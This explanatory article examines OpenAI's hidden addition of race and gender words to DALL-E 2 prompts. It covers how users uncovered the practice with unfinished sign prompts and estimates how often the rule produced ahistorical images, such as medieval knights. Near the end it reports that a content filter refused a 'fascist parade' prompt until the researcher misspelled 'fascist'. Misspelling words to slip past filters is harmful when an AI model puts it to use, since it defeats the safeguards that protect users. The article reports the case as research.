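# Hidden Diversity Words in DALL-E 2 Prompts and the Historical Accuracy of the Images

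## DALL-E 2 and its pictures of people before July 2022

DALL-E 2 was a program that generated pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released it in 2022. In July of that year, OpenAI began adding words for race and gender, such as "black" or "female", to some of the descriptions users typed, without showing them the changed text. It did this to make the people in the pictures more varied. The next version, DALL-E 3, and Google's Gemini used variants of this method. Gemini's pictures of past centuries sometimes showed people whose race or gender contradicted the historical record.

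A prompt is the text a user gives an image generator to describe the wanted picture. The image model is the network that turns this text into a picture. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2's image model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The system is the whole product, which includes the image model and everything OpenAI built around it, such as filters that refuse certain prompts, a check that rejects uploaded photographs of realistic faces, and automated and human monitoring. Users' prompts went through the rest of the system before reaching the image model, so the pictures could change from one day to the next without any change to the network.

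OpenAI introduced the first DALL-E in January 2021. On its product page, *DALL·E 2*, the company reported that the new system had four times the resolution and that evaluators preferred it for photorealism 88.8% of the time. A photorealistic portrait usually has to depict a person's race and sex, which a blurred figure can leave unclear. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) argue that the realism of DALL-E 2's pictures turned a public debate about the dangers of language models into one about image models, with racial bias as the main concern.

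OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages. In February 2022 it asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The preview opened on 6 April to about 400 people, including some OpenAI employees and board members, and none of them could use the pictures commercially. Six weeks later, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over three million images and that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 users a week. The beta, a public trial version, began on 20 July. OpenAI started inviting a million people from its waiting list, sold them credits for prompts that each produced four pictures, and gave them the right to sell the pictures, according to its announcement *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

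The number of users then grew quickly. When OpenAI removed the waiting list in September, its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million active users. In November the company opened an API, which lets other firms' software call the model, and OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than three million users. OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from the API on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, and lists it as "Shut down" on its model page.

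### Who appeared when the prompt left it open

An image model's default depictions are the people it draws when the prompt doesn't mention race or gender. OpenAI described DALL-E 2's defaults in "Risks and Limitations", the system card it published with the preview. The company wrote that the model "inherits various biases from its training data" and that its pictures sometimes reinforce stereotypes.

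Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* described the pictures for "CEO" as showing only white-passing men in business suits, and those for "nurse" and "personal assistant" as showing women. Vox reprinted two more sets from the same OpenAI document, one for lawyers and one for a flight attendant, as further examples of gender and racial bias. A few screens of sample pictures are too few to estimate a rate, and OpenAI called its analysis preliminary. Still, a model that drew men and women equally often would rarely fill a whole screen with men, so the samples are decent evidence of a strong skew for those words, though much weaker evidence about the model's pictures of people in general.

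For the first months, OpenAI did not change DALL-E 2's defaults. It relied mostly on early users, asking them not to share photorealistic pictures with faces and to flag problematic ones. Jang thought this had limited the harm, and perhaps it had, since fewer such pictures reached the public.

All of these job titles are underspecified prompts, meaning that they mention a person, such as "a firefighter", without stating race or gender. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) cites a point by Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran that any description of a scene, beyond the most trivial, leaves things out, so the gap is not the user's mistake. The model has to "fill in the blanks" with whatever it learned from its training data. If someone types "a portrait of a teacher", the model supplies the teacher's skin colour, age and sex.

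Hutchinson and his co-authors proposed that an image generator could respond to a vague prompt with either a vague picture or a varied set of pictures that covers the possibilities. Fraser and colleagues found that vague pictures do turn up occasionally, with the subject facing away from the camera or an object hiding the face. But DALL-E 2's selling point was photorealism, so vague pictures were never going to be its usual output. That left the varied set, but the pictures DALL-E 2 produced by default lacked variety.

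### Where the skew came from

The training pictures explain most of this pattern. An image model learns to match the distribution of its training data. If most pictures captioned "CEO" on the internet show white men, a model that has learned its task well will mostly draw white men for "CEO". Offert and Phan go further than OpenAI did, arguing that the model made no statistical error and portrayed "with devastating accuracy" the whiteness that has long dominated Western visual culture. They are right about the mechanism, even if one rejects the rest of their argument. A model can accurately reflect the pictures people have put online and still misrepresent who actually exists, and better training on the same pictures won't correct this.

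The other cause was OpenAI's own filtering of the training data. Before training DALL-E 2, the company removed violent and sexual images so that the model would not learn to produce them. It built classifiers to find these images, starting from a few hundred labelled examples per category and adding harder cases over several rounds. It set the classifiers to catch as much as possible, even if that meant discarding harmless pictures. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI says most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

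To test the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, DALL-E 2's predecessor, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced images of almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why filtering out sexual images would lead to fewer women in pictures of executives. The internet may present women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also have been biased and wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women. Either way, the training data would contain fewer women of every sort, including executives. The captions support this, since the word "woman" appeared in them 14% less often after filtering, and the word "man" only 6% less often.

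OpenAI tried to undo this damage by reweighting, which means making some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. In its toy example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. Two thirds of the remaining pictures are cats, so a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Reweighting corrects this by doubling the training loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) on every dog picture, which has the same effect as including each one twice.

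With real data nobody wants to list the affected categories by hand. So the company trained another classifier, which looked at an image and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, having seen equal numbers from both. Each image x in the filtered data then received the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data. The classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both sets, so this ratio equals the image's frequency in the unfiltered data divided by its frequency in the filtered data, and weighting the filtered images by it restores the original mixture. In the toy example, dogs get a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, which is again a factor of two. However,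 no weight can bring back a kind of picture that the filters removed completely. OpenAI also kept the classifier weak on purpose, because a stronger one might have learned the filters' own rule instead of the broad categories that the filters had made less common.

The reweighting worked by OpenAI's measure. When the company counted each caption by the weight of its image, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both returned to within about 1% of their original values. The retrained GLIDE model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are only a proxy for what the pictures show, and it published frequencies for gender but not for race.

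Reweighting was meant to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew mostly men for "a ceo". Even perfect reweighting would only have restored that skew. OpenAI listed reweighting among the measures it had applied to DALL-E 2's data, but its risk document still showed only men for "CEO". Perhaps the original data were enough to produce that result, or perhaps reweighting carried over from GLIDE less well than the company hoped. The published tests don't show which. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI narrowed the filters themselves, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

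### Data, model or prompt

A developer who dislikes the default depictions can act in three places: on the training data, on the model, or on the prompt.

Changing the training data is the most fundamental fix, since the model learns everything about people from that data, but it is slow. Developers have to decide on the right mixture for every kind of person in hundreds of millions of pictures, find or reweight the pictures, and train the model again. OpenAI called fixing the biases of the original dataset "a difficult sociotechnical task" and left it out of its reweighting work.

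Changing the model means fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little further on selected examples. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vice that the company was exploring this for particular biases. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, but it still requires suitable pictures and computing time. It also requires testing afterwards, because a network adjusted to draw more women as executives may also have changed in unintended ways.

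The prompt is by far the cheapest and quickest of the three to change. Software between the user and the image model can add a word to the text in a fraction of a second. The developer needs no new pictures or training, the change takes effect with the next request, and the developer can withdraw it the same day if it goes badly. However, the model has learned nothing new, so the old defaults return if the software stops adding the word. The software also alters the user's own description of what they want, which someone might reasonably care about even if they like the picture.

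Offert and Phan centre their criticism on that last point. They write that editing prompts "did not fix the model but the user", and they regard it as a quick technical patch by a company worried about its sales. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI was about to admit a million new users and had good reason to prefer a measure it could adjust within hours. The timing fits both readings, since OpenAI announced the technique on 18 July 2022, two days before it opened the beta.

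OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the technique would make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It was applied "at the system level" whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. Early users' reports of biased pictures had helped to shape it. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI expected to improve the technique as it gathered more data. The post announcing the beta repeated the description almost word for word, with "CEO" in place of "firefighter".

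OpenAI chose the population of the world as its standard, rather than the population of firefighters or of any given country or century. The company mentioned no exception for prompts set in a particular place or time.

OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. Someone who compared pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen a more even spread of race and gender. Offert and Phan describe two natural but wrong guesses about the cause: that the company had greatly improved the way it sampled pictures from the model, or that it had found a way to shift what the model had learned. The phrase "at the system level" suggested a change in the software around the network rather than in the network itself, but OpenAI did not say which part of that software had changed.

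## How the added words were discovered

On 18 July, the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio posted the results of giving DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", which left the words on the sign unspecified. According to Offert and Phan, the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI's new technique was to add words for race and gender to some users' prompts.

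New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) described three similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang's first prompt was "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". For "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", it drew a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The third prompt, for a stick figure in pixel art "in front of a text sign that says", produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE" underneath.

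Other users posted more examples over the following days. It isn't certain that all three pictures were Zhang's, because The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* credits the first to someone called Benjamin and only the two pixel-art ones to "Richard". If that is right, two people got the same kind of result separately, which slightly strengthens the evidence.

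### Why the signs were good evidence

The trick depends on the added word's position in the prompt. Suppose someone types "a person holding a sign that says", and software adds "black" to the end before the prompt reaches the image model. The model then receives "a person holding a sign that says black". OpenAI meant "black" to describe the person, but in this sentence it is the text of the sign. With a finished prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter", the same word would have affected the firefighter's appearance, and nobody could have told from one picture whether a hidden word or the model's training was responsible.

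Readable text was also unusual in DALL-E 2's images. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that such models often produce odd images, but rarely coherent text "unless it's in the prompt".

DALL-E 2 struggled to spell text even when the prompt contained it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* reprinted an example from OpenAI in which a sign that should have read "Deep Learning" came out as "Deinp Lerpt" or "Diep Deep". An early user who writes as Swimmer963 probably spent dozens of hours testing the program before the July change. Swimmer963's *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022) reports that it "really really cannot spell", apart from the occasional word it gets right by coincidence.

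The Decoder thought DALL-E 2 probably spelled poorly because of CLIP, the part that converts a prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Those numbers may capture what a picture should be about while losing much of the spelling. The model also receives text in chunks that can be several letters long, so it has to learn from its training pictures which letters each chunk contains. A correctly spelled word that nobody had requested therefore needed an explanation.

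Misspelled words in the images could also be evidence of the added words. Offert and Phan reproduce a picture from Baio's prompt with a typical DALL-E 2 error, a word with roughly the right letters put together wrongly. A model rendering a word from its prompt would often make this kind of mistake.

The writing in Zhang's pictures also matched the people, which was a further clue. A Black woman held the sign reading "BLACK", a woman held the one reading "FEMALE", and "BLACK MALE" appeared under a man. A single word in the prompt could easily affect both the writing and the person's appearance, since the image model has no firm rule for which part of a picture a word applies to.

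### Other ways to explain the words

Nearly all the words in the published accounts describe someone's race or gender, which is hard to explain by luck, the simplest alternative explanation. Luck should have produced readable words of every kind, such as "hello" or "sale". It could still explain why some users saw readable words at all. The Daily Beast wrote that the words turned up only "occasionally", and people tend to post the pictures that surprise them rather than the blank signs and the gibberish. If enough users try the same thing, some of them will get a readable word by chance.

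A more serious alternative explanation is that the words came from the training data. Many photographs of people holding signs come from protests, and protest signs often mention race or women's rights. A model trained on enough of these photographs might write "BLACK" on an empty sign without any hidden instruction. Swimmer963's tests show that something like this can happen. The only word DALL-E 2 could spell consistently was "STOP", and only on a stop sign, presumably because it had been trained on so many pictures of stop signs that it had learned the word as part of the object.

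That theory explains "BLACK" reasonably well but explains "FEMALE" and "BLACK MALE" poorly, since they sound more like entries on a form than slogans. Two of Zhang's three prompts also asked for pixel art, one of them for a stick figure, and such images look little like news photographs. The timing is another problem, because any protest photographs in the training data had been there since before the preview opened in April, yet users reported the words only in July. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, though, since nobody had much reason to try unfinished signs before the announcement.

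OpenAI could have produced the new faces by fine-tuning the model on more varied pictures of people, but that would not readily explain why the word "FEMALE" appeared on a sign.

Two further checks would have nearly settled the question: comparing results from the same unfinished prompts before and after 18 July, and trying a prompt that already stated race and gender, such as "an Asian man holding a sign that says". OpenAI's announced rule would not have changed that second kind of prompt, so the extra words should have disappeared if the rule was adding them, while the influence of protest photographs would have stayed about the same. No published account reports either check. New Scientist wanted to run its own tests, but OpenAI declined to give it access.

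Even without those checks, the most likely explanation by far was prompt augmentation, which means adding words to a user's prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI then confirmed this explanation.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what it kept back

An OpenAI spokesperson told New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a particular race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI's 18 July announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, had not mentioned any change to the prompt.

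The confirmation established that OpenAI was changing the text and that it chose the words by a weighted draw. However, the signs match the spokesperson's description only loosely. "BLACK MALE" gives a race and a gender, as described, but "BLACK" and "FEMALE" give only one each. The system may sometimes have added a single word, or it may have added two and the image model may have left one out, which is plausible given its trouble with "Deep Learning". "Africa" is a place rather than a race, though it could easily be "African" with a letter missing. Baio's prompt, at least as Offert and Phan quote it, also didn't mention a person.

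OpenAI never published the list of words or the weights, and it didn't explain how it had divided the world's population into races to calculate the weights. Different divisions would give different weights, so the spokesperson's phrase doesn't fully specify them.

The company also didn't say where in the prompt it added the words. Offert and Phan say the words went at the end, and the signs show that some did, because only a word at the end would complete Zhang's sentence. But the tests could have missed words added elsewhere. If the system had sometimes changed "a person" to "a black person", the sentence would still have been unfinished, and the sign would probably have stayed blank or filled with nonsense.

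The share of prompts that OpenAI changed is also unknown. Baio concluded that it changed some but not all of them. A user could have estimated a minimum for one prompt by running it a few hundred times and counting the pictures with readable race or gender words. The true share would have been higher, since DALL-E 2 must have garbled some of the added words beyond recognition. The published accounts give examples but no counts, so they don't allow even this rough estimate. When Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested DALL-E 2 the following year in *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, they still noted that few technical details were available, so any account of the full rule is a reconstruction.

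### Secrecy and consent

OpenAI hid the changed prompts, so users could not tell which details of a particular picture came from their own words, which from the model's training and which from the words OpenAI had added.

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI, complained in New Scientist that such secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how good these models are and how much bias they have picked up from the internet. Without openness about the method, Aitken said, "there's always going to be speculation" about what a company has done.

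The user who started the OpenAI forum thread *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse* called it "quite immoral" to change people's prompts without their consent, and thought the company should build a better dataset instead. The user also pointed out that people who want a very exact picture sometimes choose their words to fit the captions the model was trained on, and a hidden added word can spoil that work. The user expected this to matter more once other companies' software could call DALL-E.

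One user in the thread disagreed that OpenAI was forcing diversity on people. The user recalled that the prompt "beautiful women" used to produce white-looking women, while DALL-E readily drew Black people when a prompt asked for them, and suggested that "no default ethnicity" might be a fairer description of the change. The same user also linked to pictures for the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the system had apparently overridden the stated ethnicity. That would have broken OpenAI's announced rule, but the person who started the thread thought it was a bad example.

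A second forum post, *Would pay to use the original DALL-E 2, not the downgraded one*, illustrates Aitken's point about speculation. The poster, who tests AI programs, compared old and new pictures for the same prompts and believed that DALL-E 2 had got worse. The poster suspected hidden words, a weaker model, or both, and objected more to "secretly giving worse or altered results" than to open blocking.

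Yet four of the five listed prompts didn't ask for people. They asked for the cartoon character Spongebob, a Pikachu toy, and cats dressed and behaving like people. The fifth asked for a woman playing pinball, and the tester had tried adding "Asian woman" to stop the system from choosing its own words. The new picture was still disappointing, and the tester couldn't tell whether the extra words had ruined the prompt or the system had added more. If OpenAI's rule worked as described, it should have left the cat prompts unchanged, and ordinary variation between pictures could explain much of the difference. But the tester couldn't see the final prompts, so couldn't rule out hidden words.

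In *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, Salvaggio (2023) extended the objection to research. "Shadow prompting" is Salvaggio's term for changing a user's request without telling them, by analogy with shadow banning, where a social network hides someone's posts without telling them.

Outside researchers have little access to closed systems like OpenAI's, so they learn about these systems mostly by trying prompts and observing the results. Salvaggio found, for example, that DALL-E 2 would draw "men kissing men" but not "women kissing women", and inferred from the missing picture that the second prompt was more likely to lead to pornographic pictures. If the system had quietly replaced the prompt with a milder one, a researcher would have seen an innocent picture and learned much less. Salvaggio wanted companies to disclose such changes, use them sparingly and give independent researchers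 access to the relevant data.

The case for changing prompts by default rests on how people use these programs. Fraser and colleagues point out that a user who gets four white male lawyers has to notice the bias and care about it before asking for a "dark-skinned, female lawyer", and then has to spend time and money on further prompts. The money was a much smaller obstacle than noticing and caring, since OpenAI charged $15 for 115 prompts, or about 13 cents each. Someone who needs a picture of a lawyer for a slide will probably take the first good one, and if thousands of people do the same, the model's defaults determine what most of the published pictures look like. Even a careful user will leave some traits unspecified, and Fraser and colleagues note that the woman in the corrected picture may still be young, thin and able-bodied.

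Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder and had explained the sign trick on TikTok in August, defended the added words on similar grounds. Fiesler told The Daily Beast that they were "better than nothing" and that one could argue "the output is what matters", because the pictures are what people see.

These are good reasons for a system to vary its pictures without waiting for a request, but not for hiding how it does so. OpenAI could have added the same words with the same weights and shown users the full prompt. Secrecy is useful in filters against abuse because, as Salvaggio acknowledges, people can't easily work around a change they don't know about. The diversity words didn't need that protection, since OpenAI's rule let a user who wanted a white man get one by typing "white man".

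## Which prompts were changed, and why prompts about the past were caught

Few people asking for a medieval English knight would type "white" and "male", because the rest of the prompt already implies both. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's rule didn't account for what a prompt implied.

### The rule, step by step

OpenAI's statements and the pictures of signs suggest that the system handled a prompt in five steps.

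1. Software checked whether the prompt described a person. OpenAI confirmed this condition but didn't explain how the software tested for it.
2. The software checked whether the prompt already stated a race or gender. OpenAI confirmed this as well, but it is only an inference that the check looked for particular words, such as "Black" or "woman".
3. If the prompt described a person and left these details out, the software drew a race and a gender at random. OpenAI confirmed that it weighted the draw by the world's population.
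4. The software added the drawn words to the prompt. OpenAI confirmed this, and the signs show that at least some of the words went at the end.
5. The image model drew a picture from the longer prompt. OpenAI didn't spell this out, but it is the simplest explanation of how the words got onto the signs.

The first two steps are vague. New Scientist paraphrased the rule as covering "a generic person", which would exclude named people such as Henry VIII. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only "a person", and two days later OpenAI wrote of "an individual", so it is unclear whether a crowd of soldiers would count. Baio's prompt "a sign that spells" mentioned nobody, yet race and gender words still appeared, so the software may have been looser than any of these descriptions.

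The condition that a prompt "does not specify race or gender" is also ambiguous. "A medieval queen" gives a gender but no race, so the system would have added a race if one missing detail was enough, but left the prompt alone if both had to be missing. In October 2023, Offert and Phan asked DALL-E 2 for a woman and then for a lawyer, each with a sign whose wording the prompt left out. They read a garbled "East Asia" on the lawyer's sign, so OpenAI was apparently still adding words fifteen months after its announcement. The woman's sign could have settled the ambiguity, since that prompt gave a gender but no race, but they didn't decode it.

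"East Asia" is a region, like the "Africa" that appeared on a sign in July 2022. OpenAI may have calculated its weights from regional populations, because those figures are easy to find and there is no worldwide census by race. This is a guess, but it would explain why the words included place names.

### A medieval English knight

The prompt "a medieval English knight" describes a person and doesn't specify race or gender, so it meets OpenAI's condition just as "firefighter" does. But the period and place nearly determine both, since knights were men, with very rare exceptions, and almost everyone in medieval England was white.

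A check for explicit race words misses what "medieval English knight" implies about race, because no single word implies it. "English" doesn't settle anyone's race today, so it is reasonable to vary race in images of "an English firefighter". The word only becomes informative about race when combined with "medieval". A longer list of race words would therefore not have helped. Even a much more sophisticated check would have failed if it still only tested whether the prompt stated a race, because the knight prompt didn't.

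Other prompts about the past imply a person's race or gender, but not both. "A medieval English peasant" could be a man or a woman, so adding "female" would keep the image accurate, but adding "South Asian" would not. Adding "female" to "a Roman legionary" would make the image inaccurate because the soldiers were men, but a range of ethnicities would be accurate because the army recruited from Britain to Syria. OpenAI's announced rule treated both prompts like the firefighter prompt, which implies neither race nor gender.

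How often this would go wrong depends on the weights, which OpenAI never published, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the software picks "male" half of the time and "white" 15% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that the drawn words fit the knight, m, is then 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Let q be the share of images that the system changes. An image goes wrong if the system changes it and the words don't fit, which has a probability of q(1 − m). The image is fine with probability 1 − q(1 − m), and the chance that all n images are fine is this number raised to the power n. A picture of a past person or group whose race or gender contradicts the historical record is an ahistorical depiction, and the chance of getting at least one is

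1 − (1 − q(1 − m))ⁿ.

DALL-E 2 returned four images per prompt, so n = 4. If the system changes half of all images, each knight has a 46% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is 1 − 0.5375⁴, or about 92%. On average, nearly two of the four would be wrong. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong knight for other values of q and m.

| Share of images changed (q) | Only a white man fits (m = 0.075) | Any man fits (m = 0.5) | Most people fit (m = 0.9) |
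|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 19% | 4% |
| 25% | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 92% | 68% | 19% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 94% | 34% |

For a prompt as narrow as the knight, the exact weights hardly matter. If the software never picked the combination of white and male, the chance of at least one wrong image in a set of four would rise only from 92% to 94% at q = 0.5. The share of changed images matters much more. The problem also affects prompts about places outside Europe. If the software picked "East Asian" 20% of the time, a prompt for a male official at the Ming court that didn't state his race or gender would produce at least one wrong image in four about 91% of the time.

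The formula assumes that the image model follows the added words and that pictures from unchanged prompts are historically accurate. The second assumption seems safe for knights, because DALL-E 2 so often drew white men without the added words. Some errors would also be invisible, because a closed visor hides a knight's face.

The formula also treats the four images as separate draws, which is a bigger simplification. If the software drew words once per prompt and used them for all four images, the chance would be 46%, and the user would see either four wrong knights or none. OpenAI didn't say which method it used. Separate draws are more likely, because a single draw would have given four CEOs of the same race and gender, which would have defeated much of the purpose.

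The real q may well have been lower than a half. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) examined 50 DALL-E 2 images for the prompt "person" and found that 70% showed men and at least 70% showed white people. If those images date from after July 2022, they give a rough upper limit on q. Even if every unchanged image showed a white person, the system changed at most about 35% of the images, given the invented weight of 15%. The chance of at least one wrong knight would then be 79%. But changing 35% of the images should have produced about five people of East or Southeast Asian descent, who make up nearly 30% of the world's population, and the study found none. Perhaps q was lower still, or the rule wasn't active for these images.

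Offert and Phan cite a more extreme result from researchers at Hugging Face and Leipzig University, who found that DALL-E 2 drew people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO". At that rate, q would be about 3% for one of OpenAI's own examples, and the chance of at least one wrong knight would be about 11%. This result is hard to reconcile with the large improvement OpenAI reported, so the rule may not have applied in that test.

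### The wrong population

No mix of people is obviously right for the prompt "firefighter". The choice depends on values as well as facts, because pictures influence people's ideas of who can become a firefighter. Matching the world's population was a defensible choice for such prompts.

The prompt "a medieval English knight" specifies a population, so the right weights are the shares of each race and gender within that population. The software drew from P(race, gender) when it should have drawn from P(race, gender | role, place, period). OpenAI had a good reason to ignore the role, since it wanted to counter stereotypes about jobs. But it also ignored the place and period by using one set of weights for everyone.

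Weighting the added words by the world's population in the century depicted wouldn't have helped much. About a quarter of the world's people lived in Europe in 1900, compared with less than a tenth today. Weights for 1900 would therefore have produced more Europeans, but they would still have put Chinese women in images of Queen Victoria's cabinet.

One can fairly defend varied pictures for "a knight" with no period or place by arguing that a picture of a knight is fiction anyway, and that theatres often cast historical roles without regard to race. Such a prompt could easily be for a fantasy game. The defence is much weaker when the prompt names a real time and place, because the user may want the picture for a history lesson.

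Leaving the prompts unchanged wouldn't guarantee accurate images either. Historians commonly estimate that about a quarter of the cowboys on the cattle trails after the American Civil War were Black, so always showing four white cowboys would also mislead people. OpenAI's rule would have added some Black cowboys, but about half of the cowboys it changed would have been women.

Offert and Phan argue that the ahistorical pictures from Google's Gemini erase the injustices that made diversity measures necessary. This seems right for institutions that excluded people. A picture of a Victorian parliament with women on the benches hides the fact that the law kept them out. Google later admitted that Gemini's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as quoted in GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history*, and the same could be said of the rule OpenAI had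 announced for DALL-E 2.

### When the user had stated an identity

The rule could also override an identity that the user had stated. If the software looked for a short list of words such as "white", "Black" and "Asian", it would have found none of them in "a Norwegian fisherman" and might have added "Hispanic". The list could also produce false matches. In "a knight on a white horse", the software might have treated "white" as the knight's race and left the prompt unchanged, in which case the knight would have been historically accurate only because of the mistake.

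The reported example of an overridden identity, "Mario as a real Italian man" from the forum thread *DALLE*, is weak evidence. The forum user who shared the pictures had found the link in Reddit comments. Mario is a cartoon character, so viewers have no real face to compare the pictures with and must judge from appearance alone whether a man is Italian. "Italian" is also a nationality, so the system could have added a race without violating OpenAI's rule as worded.

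The thread's last activity was on 18 July 2022, according to a list of related topics under a later forum post, *DALLE3 highly biases characters wearing hijabs?* (2023). OpenAI made its announcement the same day, so there was very little time for anyone to repeat the test. The user who shared the link had also found that DALL-E drew Black people when asked, so any gaps in the check probably involved less obvious words.

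### Reports of ahistorical images

Few reports of ahistorical DALL-E 2 images can be dated to 2022, and those are anecdotal. The clearest case is in Offert's *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)* (2023). In October 2022, Offert tried the prompt "Laocoön and His Sons, between 27 BC and 68 AD", the title and date of an ancient marble sculpture in which sea serpents attack a Trojan priest and his two sons. DALL-E 2 generated a serene Black family, and Offert attributes their race to OpenAI's diversity measure.

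That is plausible, since the model's default depictions were heavily white, but Offert doesn't show a picture made without added words for comparison. The prompt also fits the announced rule badly, because Laocoön is a named figure rather than a generic person and "His Sons" states a gender. Either the software changed more prompts than OpenAI's description suggests, or the image model drew a Black family without any hidden word. Laocoön is also mythical, so the picture contradicts a famous sculpture more than any record of real people.

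DALL-E 2 could get a historical prompt wrong even without added race words. For "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing, Offert got a soldier looking proudly at a tank. The lack of agony in the Laocoön picture was probably the same kind of mistake, and an added word would explain only the family's race.

On 29 March 2023, a user made a similar complaint about Adobe's image generator, Firefly. In *The injection of racial modifiers ruins some prompts* (2023), the user, who had asked for a "Soviet Style propaganda poster of a female cosmonaut", concluded that Adobe was adding races to prompts "just like Dall-E". The user compared the result only with a picture from Stable Diffusion, a different image model, which can't show what Firefly would have drawn from the unchanged prompt. Soviet posters often showed people of many nationalities,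 so a non-white cosmonaut would not clearly be an error.

The lack of reports is some evidence that such errors were less common than the 92% in the example. DALL-E 2 had well over a million users by then, and at that rate almost everyone who asked for a medieval knight would have seen an inaccurate one on the first try. Perhaps q was low, or OpenAI exempted some historical prompts without announcing it.

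But errors might have gone unreported for other reasons. OpenAI's content policy banned political content, and the system refused Offert's prompt for "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935" until Offert left the first "s" out of "fascist". The filters would have stopped many of the prompts most likely to cause a scandal before they reached the image model. Someone who got an unexpected knight also couldn't tell whether a hidden word had caused it, and could just try again.

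## How an added word changes the picture

DALL-E 2's image model had no separate control for a person's race or sex. An added "black" or "female" was one more word in the prompt, and it could change the clothes, the background or another person as well as the face. The calculation for the medieval knight left out these effects because it was based on the assumption that the image model follows whatever words the software adds.

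### From prompt to picture

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) described how the model worked. The public product used a modified version of this design, which OpenAI trained for longer and on a larger dataset. The design depends on CLIP, a network OpenAI had built to match pictures with captions. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. Training pushes each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021, *GLIDE*).

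DALL-E 2 drew a picture in four steps.

1. CLIP's text encoder turned the prompt, including any added words, into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior took the prompt and its text embedding and produced an image embedding, meaning the numbers that CLIP might assign to a picture with that caption.
3. A network called the decoder drew a small picture, 64 pixels on each side, from the image embedding and, optionally, the prompt.
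4. Two more networks enlarged the picture to 256 and then 1,024 pixels on each side. In the published version, they didn't use the prompt.

In symbols, with y for the prompt, z for the image embedding and x for the picture,

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y).

The last term represents the prior, and the one before it represents the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues called the design unCLIP because, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains, the decoder reverses what CLIP does by turning an embedding back into a picture.

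An added word could therefore act in each of the first three steps, but it probably affected the picture mainly through the image embedding. When Ramesh and colleagues kept the embedding fixed and made the decoder follow its instructions more strongly, the lighting and shadows in a picture of roses became more realistic while the content stayed the same. If the embedding already represented a Black woman, the decoder would rarely have drawn a white man.

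The decoder and the better of the two priors the team tried are both diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise. To draw a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. The published decoder takes 250 steps. Different starting noise gives different pictures, so one prompt for "a firefighter" can produce four different people. Their race and sex follow the patterns in the training data unless something in the prompt changes them.

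### Guidance

A further technique, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely than ordinary diffusion would. Ho and Salimans introduced DALL-E 2's version of it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The same network learns to draw both with and without a caption, because training sometimes leaves the caption out. At each step of drawing, the network then predicts the noise twice, and the software combines the two predictions:

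ε̂(xₜ | c) = ε(xₜ | ∅) + s · (ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | ∅)).

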